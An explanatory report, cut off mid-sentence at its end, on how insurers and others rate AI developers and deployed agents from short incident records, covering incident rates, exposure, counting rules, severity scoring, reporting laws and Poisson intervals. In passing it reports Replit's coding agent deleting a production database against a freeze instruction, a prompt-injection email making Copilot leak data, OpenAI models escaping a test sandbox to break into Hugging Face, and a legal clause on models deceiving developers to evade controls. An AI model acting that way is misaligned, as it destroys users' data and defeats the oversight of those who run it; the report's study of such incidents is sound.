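# Rating AI developers and deployed systems on limited track records

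## What a rating built on a short record claims

Insurers, buyers, regulators and the public use ratings to judge which AI developers and systems are likely to fail less often or do less harm. Most of these ratings rest on short histories. Suppose two firms apply to an insurer for liability cover, and both let an AI agent handle customer refunds. An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little human oversight. The older agent has run for two years and handled 12 million requests, with 24 incidents on file. The newer one went live two months ago, has handled 1 million requests and has no incidents. The insurer must decide whether to cover each firm, and at what price.

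The two applications are invented, but insurers do face this choice. From 1 January 2027, the US insurer Cowbell will sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

A rating is a published score, grade or rank meant to help users predict how a party or system is likely to behave. The rated party is the developer, deployer or deployed system that receives the rating. The track record is the set of observed incidents, test results, comparisons or transactions on which the rating is based. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, though some sources also count events that could have caused harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, describes two typical cases.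 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes.

Exposure is the amount of use or operation during which incidents could have occurred, such as miles, messages or agent-hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The older refund agent had 24 incidents in 12 million requests, a rate of 2 per million. Leaving exposure out can reverse a conclusion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose staff led the work of Trout and colleagues, built one index of incidents with frontier AI and another of its use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%, because use multiplied by about 4.5 each year while the incident index roughly doubled. The incident index alone would suggest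 a worsening record. The company calls the data too noisy and too brief for strong conclusions, and the incident index mixes very different kinds of event.

Predictive validity is how well a rating fixed today matches outcomes observed later. The insurer cares about it more than about the accuracy of the history, because the policy will pay for next year's incidents. If the firm with the older agent swapped in a new model last week, the figure of 2 per million still describes the past two years correctly but may be a poor guide to the next year.

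### A rate, a ranking, or a pass

Whoever publishes a rating may be claiming an absolute rate, such as "about 2 incidents per million requests". An insurer needs this kind of claim in order to set a price. Trout and colleagues sketch the calculation as

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is its chance per unit of exposure. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the sector it works in, and the last adds a loading for the risk that many policyholders suffer losses at once. If the insurer uses the newer agent's raw record, the probability and the premium are both zero. No insurer would sell at that price, which is a sign that the raw figure is not a usable estimate of the rate.

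A ranking is a weaker claim than a rate, since it gives only the order. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two agents. A ranking can also be right when the measured rates are wrong. If only one incident in ten comes to light for each agent, both measured rates are ten times too low, but the order is still correct. The order becomes unreliable if one firm discloses most of its incidents and its rival discloses almost none. A buyer also can't tell from the order alone whether first and second place are far apart or nearly level.

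In a pass-or-fail rating, a pass means only that the party met a threshold. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and its mark became a test of whether they would insure a product. Somebody has to set the threshold, and users may want it at different levels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold set by whoever hands over a task. A published pass-or-fail rating replaces those private thresholds with a single one, which may suit a shop but be far too lenient for a hospital.

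### Outcomes, performance and practices

The most direct evidence is what the systems have caused. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies on voluntary submissions. An earlier, undated page from the initiative breaks the incidents down by developer. Among incidents since 2015 involving systems from the ten most often reported developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%. These shares are not adjusted for how much each developer's systems were used. OpenAI's numbers rose steeply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but a large increase in users would produce such a rise even if the product had become safer per conversation.

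Performance evidence comes from tasks that somebody observed and scored: tests, comparisons between systems, and completed transactions. Insurers already rely on tests. They often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for model errors of up to $50 million. For transactions, a current example is ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where clients leave scores for AI agents. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that by 13 May three blockchains together held more than 170,000 registered agents and just over 150,000 feedback records, less than one record per agent. A pass mark means little on so short a history. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that if the pass mark is 90,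 one top score lifts the median rated agent above it on each of the three chains.

Practice evidence covers what a developer does or publishes about safety, regardless of whether its systems have caused incidents. A rating based on this evidence is a practice grade. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven experts grade nine companies from A to F. A company with no recorded incidents can still receive such a grade. It remains an open question whether companies with better grades go on to have fewer incidents.

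The insurer with the two refund agents could use all of this. It has outcomes for the older agent and almost none for the newer one, so it would probably run the same tests on both, as Trout and colleagues recommend. Repeated trials under realistic conditions produce a table of failure types and their frequencies. It resembles an actuarial table, the insurer's usual summary of past losses, but its numbers come from simulations. The table is available immediately and describes the current system, but results from simulated requests may not carry over to real customers.

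### Why the records are short

Serious events are rare. If an agent causes one serious incident per 10 million requests and handles half a million requests a month, the average wait for the first one is 20 months. Even the pooled public record is small. Across all developers and all kinds of AI systems, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed scenarios because insurers do not yet have systematic claim histories for agents.

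Models also change faster than incidents accumulate. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from service takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with about 10 years for cars and 45 for aeroplanes. If each version of the agent above stayed in service for 8 months, about two-thirds of versions would be retired without a serious incident. Even if the versions were twice as dangerous, almost half would have no serious incident in that time.

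A deployed system can also change during the period its record covers. A motorist with ten clean years is more or less the same motorist throughout, but an agent can keep its name, web address and customers while the developer replaces the underlying model. The deploying firm may also rewrite the agent's instructions or give it new tools at any time. Insurers who assess a system once a year can therefore find at renewal that they have been covering a different one. Including older data gives the rater more exposure to work with, but those data may describe a system that no longer exists. Using only data since the last update avoids this problem but may leave just a few weeks of record.

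The records that do exist can also be hard to interpret. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says the audit trail for agents is thin and their behaviour is nondeterministic, meaning the same request can produce different actions at different times.

### Developer, model and deployment

A developer is the organisation that builds a model, and a model is one version of a trained system. A deployment is a model used for a particular job, together with the instructions, tools, data, filters and human checks a business has added. The AI Safety Index grades developers, while a standard benchmark usually scores a model. The refund agents are deployments, as are most of the AI systems a business would insure.

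A good rating for one of these does not automatically hold for another. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their guardrails, their prompts, how they look up documents and where they are used. An agent that places trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm may share a model and guardrails but still differ greatly in how likely a claim is and how much it would cost.

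One system's record can reasonably count towards another's rating to the extent that the same cause would produce the same incidents in both. A model's tendency to invent facts carries over into every product built on it, so the model's record is relevant to a new deployment with no history. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues on this basis that audits of the underlying models would help insurers of the businesses that build on them. The case for applying a deployment's record to the model is weaker. If a firm gave its agent permission to delete files it should never have touched, the fault lies with that deployment, and other users of the model have little reason to rate the model lower.

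Investigators can often find out which case applies. For insurance claims, Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the bare model, without the surrounding software, then checking the data used to adapt the model and the documents the system retrieved. If the bare model repeats the error, the error should also go on the model's record and count against every deployment that uses the model. Because outputs vary, a single rerun without the error would not rule out the model as the cause.

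An old version's record can count towards its successor's rating if both behave alike on the same tests and the surrounding controls are still in place. A developer's habits, such as how much testing it does before release, may carry over from one model to the next. Its past incident rate is less likely to carry over, because the next model may have new abilities and new users.

Public data often lack the detail for any of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that historical reports commonly show that an incident happened but not which tools or capabilities were involved. The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in the MIT tracker's breakdown.

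A good record can end up attached to software that did not earn it. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and feedback is attached to that identity. Someone who buys the token also acquires its reputation and can then run different software under it. Identities may also be easy to create, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) observes that one operator may then run many agents at once. The operator could abandon any identity that received bad scores. This is a simple form of gaming, which means raising a rating without improving what it is meant to measure.

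### How far luck can separate two equals

Suppose that the rater has solved all of this and has a clean count of incidents for the right system. The count still depends partly on luck. The usual way to describe that luck is the Poisson model, named after the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It assumes that incidents occur independently of one another and at a steady rate. The expected number of incidents is then the rate times the exposure, and the actual count scatters around that number. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k incidents is

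mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

Take two agents that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 2 incidents per million requests, and let each handle 1 million requests. The expected number is 2 for both. The possible records for either agent are:

| Incidents on record | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
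| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% |

The two agents have the same count only about 21% of the time. In about 64% of pairs, one agent has at least twice as many incidents as the other (counting any number against none), and in one pair in five the gap is three incidents or more. Ranking them by raw count would put one agent ahead on safety in roughly four cases out of five, though the two are equally safe. The problem shrinks with more exposure. If both agents handle 12 million requests, each is expected to have 24 incidents, and one has at least double the other's count in only about 3% of pairs.

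The newer refund agent had no incidents in its first two months, over 1 million requests. Taken as an estimate, that record gives an absurd rate of zero. If the agent's true rate were 2 per million, the same as the older agent's, it would still have had a clean record about one time in seven, so the record is weak support for ranking it first. If its true rate were 5 per million, the chance of a clean record would be only 0.7%. An insurer that accepts rates below 5 per million therefore has fairly good grounds to pass the newer agent, even though the same record can't settle the ranking.

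These figures depend on the model's two assumptions, and AI systems can violate both. An update can change the rate overnight. Independence fails when many deployments share a model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that after an upstream failure, all the businesses that use the model face claims at the same time. Even within one deployment, a single faulty change can produce twenty incidents in an afternoon after months without any. Clustered counts vary more than the table allows, so the incident counts of two equally safe agents can differ by even more than these figures suggest, and two quiet months are weaker evidence than the 0.7% implies.

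## Assembling the incident record

The insurer in the refund example could compare 24 incidents with none because somebody had already decided what to count. A rater making such a count has to decide which events are incidents, which reports describe the same incident, how serious each incident was, who was responsible for it and what date to assign it. Two careful raters can make different decisions and reach different counts for the same firm. Raters also rely on sources that each miss different events.

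### What counts as an incident

The main choice is whether an incident must have caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits "incident" to real-world events that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and calls a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a hazard.

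*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, distinguishes realised harm from demonstrated capability. It lists the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent as realised harm because a real party lost data. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user never clicked on the email. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

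Near misses are more common than serious harms, so they give a rater more evidence when the record is short. But their number also depends on how hard a firm looks for them and whether it publishes what it finds. A firm that pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses will probably have more near misses on file than a rival that does not, even if the first firm's product is safer. It is therefore better to count near misses separately from harms.

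### One incident or several

A single incident, such as a deleted database, may lead to ten news articles, a company statement and a lawsuit. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidate events. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or a vendor and date, or that had similar titles. A curator reviewed every link. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records. Without this step, the count would have been almost a quarter higher, and the most widely reported events would have been counted most often.

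The registry counts an attack campaign as one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. It counts the disclosure of a weakness and a later attack that exploits it as two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of realised harm. Records can therefore represent very different amounts of damage. One covers code that ran on 16 users' machines without their consent, and another covers a package downloaded more than 30,000 times.

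How incidents should be counted depends on what the rating is for. Suppose a faulty model update makes the refund agents of 50 firms pay the wrong customers. The developer has made one error, but an insurer that covers 30 of the firms may receive 30 claims. If the rater files 50 separate incidents, the developer looks as bad as one whose model failed in 50 unrelated ways. Recording one incident with a list of affected deployments serves both people assessing the developer and insurers. Counting by cause also better fits the Poisson model's assumption that incidents are independent.

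### How serious it was

Experts who read the same reports often disagree about severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The initiative measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

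κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on the incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act ("moderate").

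The pilot then tested eight large language models, because the MIT tracker uses such a model to classify its reports. The benchmark was the set of labels the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, cause and general type of risk. On the EU risk level, four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent of the eight in repeated runs, averaging 94%, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

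This is encouraging for the tracker but weak evidence for ratings. The researchers refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for scoring, so the final result may not hold on new ones, and they plan to check it on a separate set. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures the reviewers against each other but each model against a consensus that probably contains fewer mistakes than either reviewer's own labels. On severity, a model can match the reviewers and still agree with the consensus only fairly well.

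Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a minor incident, 10 for a moderate one and 100 for a severe one. A firm with five minor incidents and one severe one scores 105, but it scores only 15 if another reviewer calls the severe incident moderate. Financial loss would be a less subjective measure, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis because too few sources reported it. A rater may do better with a few categories that leave less to judgement, such as whether anyone was injured or whether data was permanently lost.

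### Who answers for it

An incident record should first establish the AI system's role. In 380 of the registry's 487 records, the agent itself acted. In 69 the AI system was the target, for example because an attacker stole data from it, and in 36 a person acted on its output. In the remaining two, the system only responded to a prompt. Kumar and colleagues mark the role as debatable in 113 records, so another curator could classify nearly a quarter of the registry differently.

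Raters must also decide which organisation is responsible for each incident. Rerunning a prompt on the bare model can help separate the developer's faults from the deployer's, but some incidents happen during tests, before any customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not name the attacker. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. An incident database entry written during those five days would have listed Hugging Face as the victim but left the developer unknown.

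OpenAI built the models, ran them and set up the test, so this incident belongs on its record. California's attorney general has since sued the company, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Responsibility would be harder to assign if an outside partner had run the test, because the partner would be responsible for the leak in the test environment and the developer for the model that exploited it. A buyer of the ordinary product should give this incident less weight than one in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off some of the safety filters for the test.

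One workable rule is to list every party with its role (built the model, ran it, tested it or suffered the harm) and count the incident once under each role. Percentage splits of blame, such as 70% to the developer and 30% to the tester, are usually arbitrary despite their apparent precision. The one precaution is to avoid adding the parties' counts together, because the total would include some incidents more than once.

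### Which date to use

The Hugging Face intrusion began around 11 July and the company detected it around 13 or 14 July, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*. The disclosure followed on 16 July and OpenAI's statement on 21 July, so the incident could be recorded under any of four dates.

An incident rate should use the date each incident occurred, because the rater has to match incidents with the use that took place at the time. That date also ties the incident to the right version of the system. If a developer replaces a model in May and an incident from April comes to light in June, a record that uses disclosure dates will attribute it to the new model. The disclosure date is still worth keeping, because anyone who later checks whether a rating predicted well needs to know which incidents the rater could have seen when assigning the rating.

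### How events reach the public databases

Editors review what the public submits to the AI Incident Database. Its form allows anonymous reports and covers hazards and software weaknesses as well as incidents, according to Longpre and colleagues' comparison of 12 reporting systems. Wei and Heim say that most of its top contributors come from civil society and that such databases lack support from industry and government. An event therefore gets in if an outsider hears of it and bothers to report it, which probably favours famous companies and striking failures. A refund agent that underpays thousands of customers by a few cents might never appear, because no single customer would notice the pattern.

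The OECD runs a monitor that groups news stories into incidents and hazards. It can record an event that no volunteer has submitted, but only if a journalist has covered it. The MIT tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps as the database. If both show a developer's incidents rising, that counts as only one piece of evidence.

A rater can estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by how much they overlap, but the estimate will be too low if both draw on the same news stories. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80 and they share 40, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Shared news stories break this assumption by increasing the overlap, which lowers the estimated total. Kumar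 and colleagues say the duplicates among their own sources can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because those sources overlap and are not a random sample.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can support

Curators add a record to the registry only if they can retrieve a supporting source and quote the passage that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first curator's labels, so the registry has no measure of independent agreement like the one in the MIT pilot. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

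The most useful finding from the registry is that the share of records involving realised harm varies widely with how the events became public. Of the 202 records of attacks in the field and safety failures with no attacker, 179 involved realised harm. Of the 285 records of research demonstrations and responsible disclosures, which are reports of a weakness or threat in a product, only 5 did. The overall share of 38% therefore depends mostly on the mix of these two groups. If researchers published many more demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents were no safer.

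A few sources can also change the result substantially. The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved realised harm. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Removing the ten largest sources leaves 166 records, of which 67 (40%) involved realised harm. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

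The same problem can create a convincing but false pattern, making autonomy seem to increase the danger from agents. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. In a separate check on the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues gave all four levels of autonomy the same mix of records. The shares then showed no steady rise, at 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% from least to most autonomous.

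A ranking of vendors would have this problem too. A company with a well-developed disclosure programme will have more records, most of them involving no harm, so it would rank badly by number of records but well by the share that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues say the registry does not support vendor rankings or deployment-risk scores, and on this evidence they are right. A rater could keep only the field and safety-failure records, but the count would still depend on whose failures become public and how much people use each product.

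The registry is more useful for choosing tests. It contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, including cases of agents running destructive commands. InjecAgent, a test suite with 1,054 cases, covers only attacks that use planted instructions. An insurer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for the kind of failure that destroyed Replit's database.

### Reports required by law

Mandatory reports should avoid some of these selection effects, because developers must file them even if no journalist is interested. California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

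The definition is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
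- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's first AI safety law did not cover even the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Air Canada's invented refund policy would be much further from qualifying. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

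The public can't see the individual reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information for the Legislature and the governor. A rater could learn from it how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which developers to attribute them to.

Illinois will have similar reporting rules from 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2029.

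New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws use the same core template. A statement in WAND's *AI regulation* says the Illinois provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, closely mirror New York law. Given the common template, a rater should not count on New York to publish reports that name developers.

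The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report to national regulators. After an amendment, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act does not require authorities to publish the individual reports. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers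 the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that mandatory reporting start with clearly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports, because broad or vague duties can discourage reporters or swamp the system with poor data. That may suit a regulator looking for early warnings, but it leaves voluntary databases to cover the ordinary failures that cause most insurance claims. Even when the law requires reporting, firms still have an incentive to conceal incidents. California's attorney general says the full extent of incidents involving OpenAI is unknown because the company has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

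### Incidents that have happened but are not yet on file

An incident may become public too late for a rater to use it. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026, but this became public only in September. A count of June's incidents made at the end of August would have missed it. The Agent Incident Registry stopped collecting incidents for its analysis on 5 September 2026, so its figures for the year also leave out incidents disclosed after that date.

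Insurers call these events "incurred but not reported". They estimate the missing number from the way earlier months filled up. Suppose a rater takes stock at the end of June and has the following invented counts for a group of similar agents:

| Month of incident | On file at month's end | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
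| February | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| March | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| April | 5 | 10 | 12 | – |
| May | 5 | 10 | – | – |
| June | 4 | – | – | – |

The latest counts add up to 30 incidents for January to March and 26 for April to June, an apparent fall of 13%. But the recent months have had less time to fill up. For January to May, the total on file doubled from 20 to 40 in the first month after the month's end. For January to April, it grew from 30 to 36 in the second month, a factor of 1.2. For January to March, it grew from 24 to 30 in the third, a factor of 1.25. If no reports arrive after that, the estimates are:

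- April: 12 × 1.25 = 15
- May: 10 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 15
- June: 4 × 2 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 12

The corrected total for April to June is 42, so incidents rose by 40%. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method.

June's estimate is fragile, since one report more or less would change it by three. The method also fails when a month has no reports, because any multiple of zero is zero. Actuaries can instead use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds the number of reports they still expect to the number on file. In this example, two-thirds of a month's incidents are missing from the record at the month's end. If a normal month has 12 incidents, the rater adds 8 to the number on file for June, even if that number is zero.

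Because of the delay, the newer refund agent's clean record gives the insurer weaker grounds for passing the agent than it seems to. At a true rate of 2 per million, the agent should have had about 2 incidents so far, one in each month. With the delays in the table, only 1 of them would be on file by now on average, so the chance of a clean file is 37%, compared with 13.5% if there were no delay. At 5 per million, the delay raises the chance from 0.7% to 8%.

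These corrections work only if reporting delays stay the same. If a developer starts to disclose incidents within days instead of months, the old factors will inflate its recent count and penalise it for being more open. Separate factors for each developer would help, but few developers have enough incidents to estimate them. The chain-ladder method also can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports, because its estimates are based only on reports that arrived late.

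## From incident counts to rates and their uncertainty

Even a complete incident record can rank two firms in the wrong order. Suppose a buyer finds 6 incidents on file for one firm and 1 for another. If the first firm's agent handled 10 million requests and the second firm's handled 1 million, the first firm has the lower rate, at 0.6 incidents per million requests compared with 1 per million.

It is easy to make this mistake with public counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the commission except Alphabet. Neither these counts nor the MIT tracker's breakdown by developer adjusts for how many people use each company's products. The Agent Incident Registry can't correct for this because it has no figures for deployed systems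 or agent runs. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report cases in which a safeguard worked.

### Choosing the unit of use

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats exposure as part of what a rater evaluates, rather than as a correction to make afterwards. The choice of unit can decide the ranking. Suppose Agent A has 8 incidents in 4 million requests and Agent B has 9 in 3 million. A has 2 incidents per million requests and B has 3, so A has the lower rate. But A takes two actions per request, such as looking up an order, while B takes six. Per million actions, A has 1 incident and B has 0.5, so B has the lower rate.

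A buyer with a fixed number of customer requests should compare incidents per request, because that rate shows how many incidents to expect. An engineer who wants to know which agent is more dependable at each step would compare incidents per action. If one agent takes more actions because its customers bring harder problems, neither rate is a fair comparison, and the rater needs figures for similar requests.

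Often nobody outside the company knows the exposure, so raters use a proxy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides autonomous-vehicle incidents by the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. For deepfakes (faked images or recordings of people), it estimates how many people have the tools from the "stars" that users give to the main software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a discount for age. Miles measure driving directly, but a star shows only that somebody took an interest in a tool, and one person may then make thousands of deepfakes while another makes none. The level of a rate based on stars therefore means little, though the rate may still show a trend if the relationship between stars and use stays steady.

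### The incident-to-usage index

The index that Trout and colleagues published in July 2026 uses proxies for both incidents and use. It combines these series:

| Incidents | Use |
|---|---|
| Incidents with generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI: notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation actions, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
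| Anthropic: banned accounts, and reports to the same centre | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI (173 filed from 2023 to 2025) | Tokens, the small units of text that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

Each series is scaled to its own 2023 value, and each index is the average of its series. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 value and the usage index 19.26 times. The ratio of the incident index to the usage index therefore fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level, the drop of around 80% mentioned earlier.

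The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the index, sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is insurable. The study's appendix does describe the index's weaknesses at length. It also reports 45 recalculations of the ratio, each leaving out one or two series, to show how far the result depends on any one source. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With a single series removed, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level.

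The exception is the version that excludes both the press-based incidents and the lawsuits, where the ratio rises steeply. Only the two companies' own disclosures remain in that version, and the incident index reaches 145.8 times its 2023 value. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data, since OpenAI's series is incomplete for 2023 and Anthropic's has no usable figure for that year. They are probably right, because a plain average of four series can't be 3.77 if two of them average 145.8, so the gaps in the 2023 data must affect the two versions differently.

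The exception is therefore poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the companies' disclosures also can't confirm the fall, which rests on press reports and lawsuits. Both can grow more slowly than use for reasons unrelated to safety. Journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the press-based series. Such underreporting would make the fall look larger than it was.

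The size of the fall also depends on which incident count is divided by which measure of use. Press-based incidents roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The only ratio calculated within one company fell by much less, 12.5% from 2024 to 2025, as OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Moderation actions are a doubtful measure of harm, because a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it, and many of the actions prevented harm. Trout and colleagues excluded one bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links, which made up over 80% of the actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024.

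Use appears to have grown faster than visible incidents. The index doesn't show how often frontier AI fails, because every series starts at 1 whatever its real level, and it can't be used to rank developers. A falling rate lowers the price of covering each request, but the incident index almost quadrupled, so an insurer that covers the whole market still faces more claims.

### The range around a small count

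A rate inherits the luck in its count. Under the Poisson model, 3 incidents on file are compatible with a wide range of expected numbers. To find the range, the rater looks for two limits:

- the lowest expected number at which 3 or more incidents would still have a 2.5% chance, which is 0.6
- the highest expected number at which 3 or fewer would still have a 2.5% chance, which is 8.8.

This is the exact 95% Poisson interval. If raters built such intervals for many parties, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true expected number. With 3 incidents in 1 million requests, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per million. The interval narrows as incidents accumulate:

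| Incidents on file | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

The interval for the older refund agent, which had 24 incidents in 12 million requests, is 1.3 to 3.0 incidents per million requests. An insurer can set a rough price from that range.

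### When there are no incidents

A clean record has no lower limit to find, but it does have an upper one. The rater asks which rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rate × exposure) = 0.05

rate = ln 20 ÷ exposure ≈ 3 ÷ exposure

The newer refund agent has no incidents in 1 million requests so, by the rule of three, the upper limit on its incident rate is 3 per million. The older agent's interval lies almost entirely below that limit, so the insurer can't say which agent is safer.

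Reporting delays weaken the bound further. With the delays assumed earlier, only half of the newer agent's incidents would be on file by now. An empty file then provides only as much evidence as 500,000 fully reported requests, and the upper limit doubles to 6 per million. The same reasoning applies to incidents that never reach the file. If only one in ten does, a million requests with no recorded incidents rules out only rates above 30 per million.

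### Comparing two parties

Suppose two agents have each handled 1 million requests, and one has 5 incidents while the other has none. If the agents were equally safe, each of the 5 incidents would be equally likely to fall to either agent, like a coin toss. The chance that all 5 fall to the same agent is

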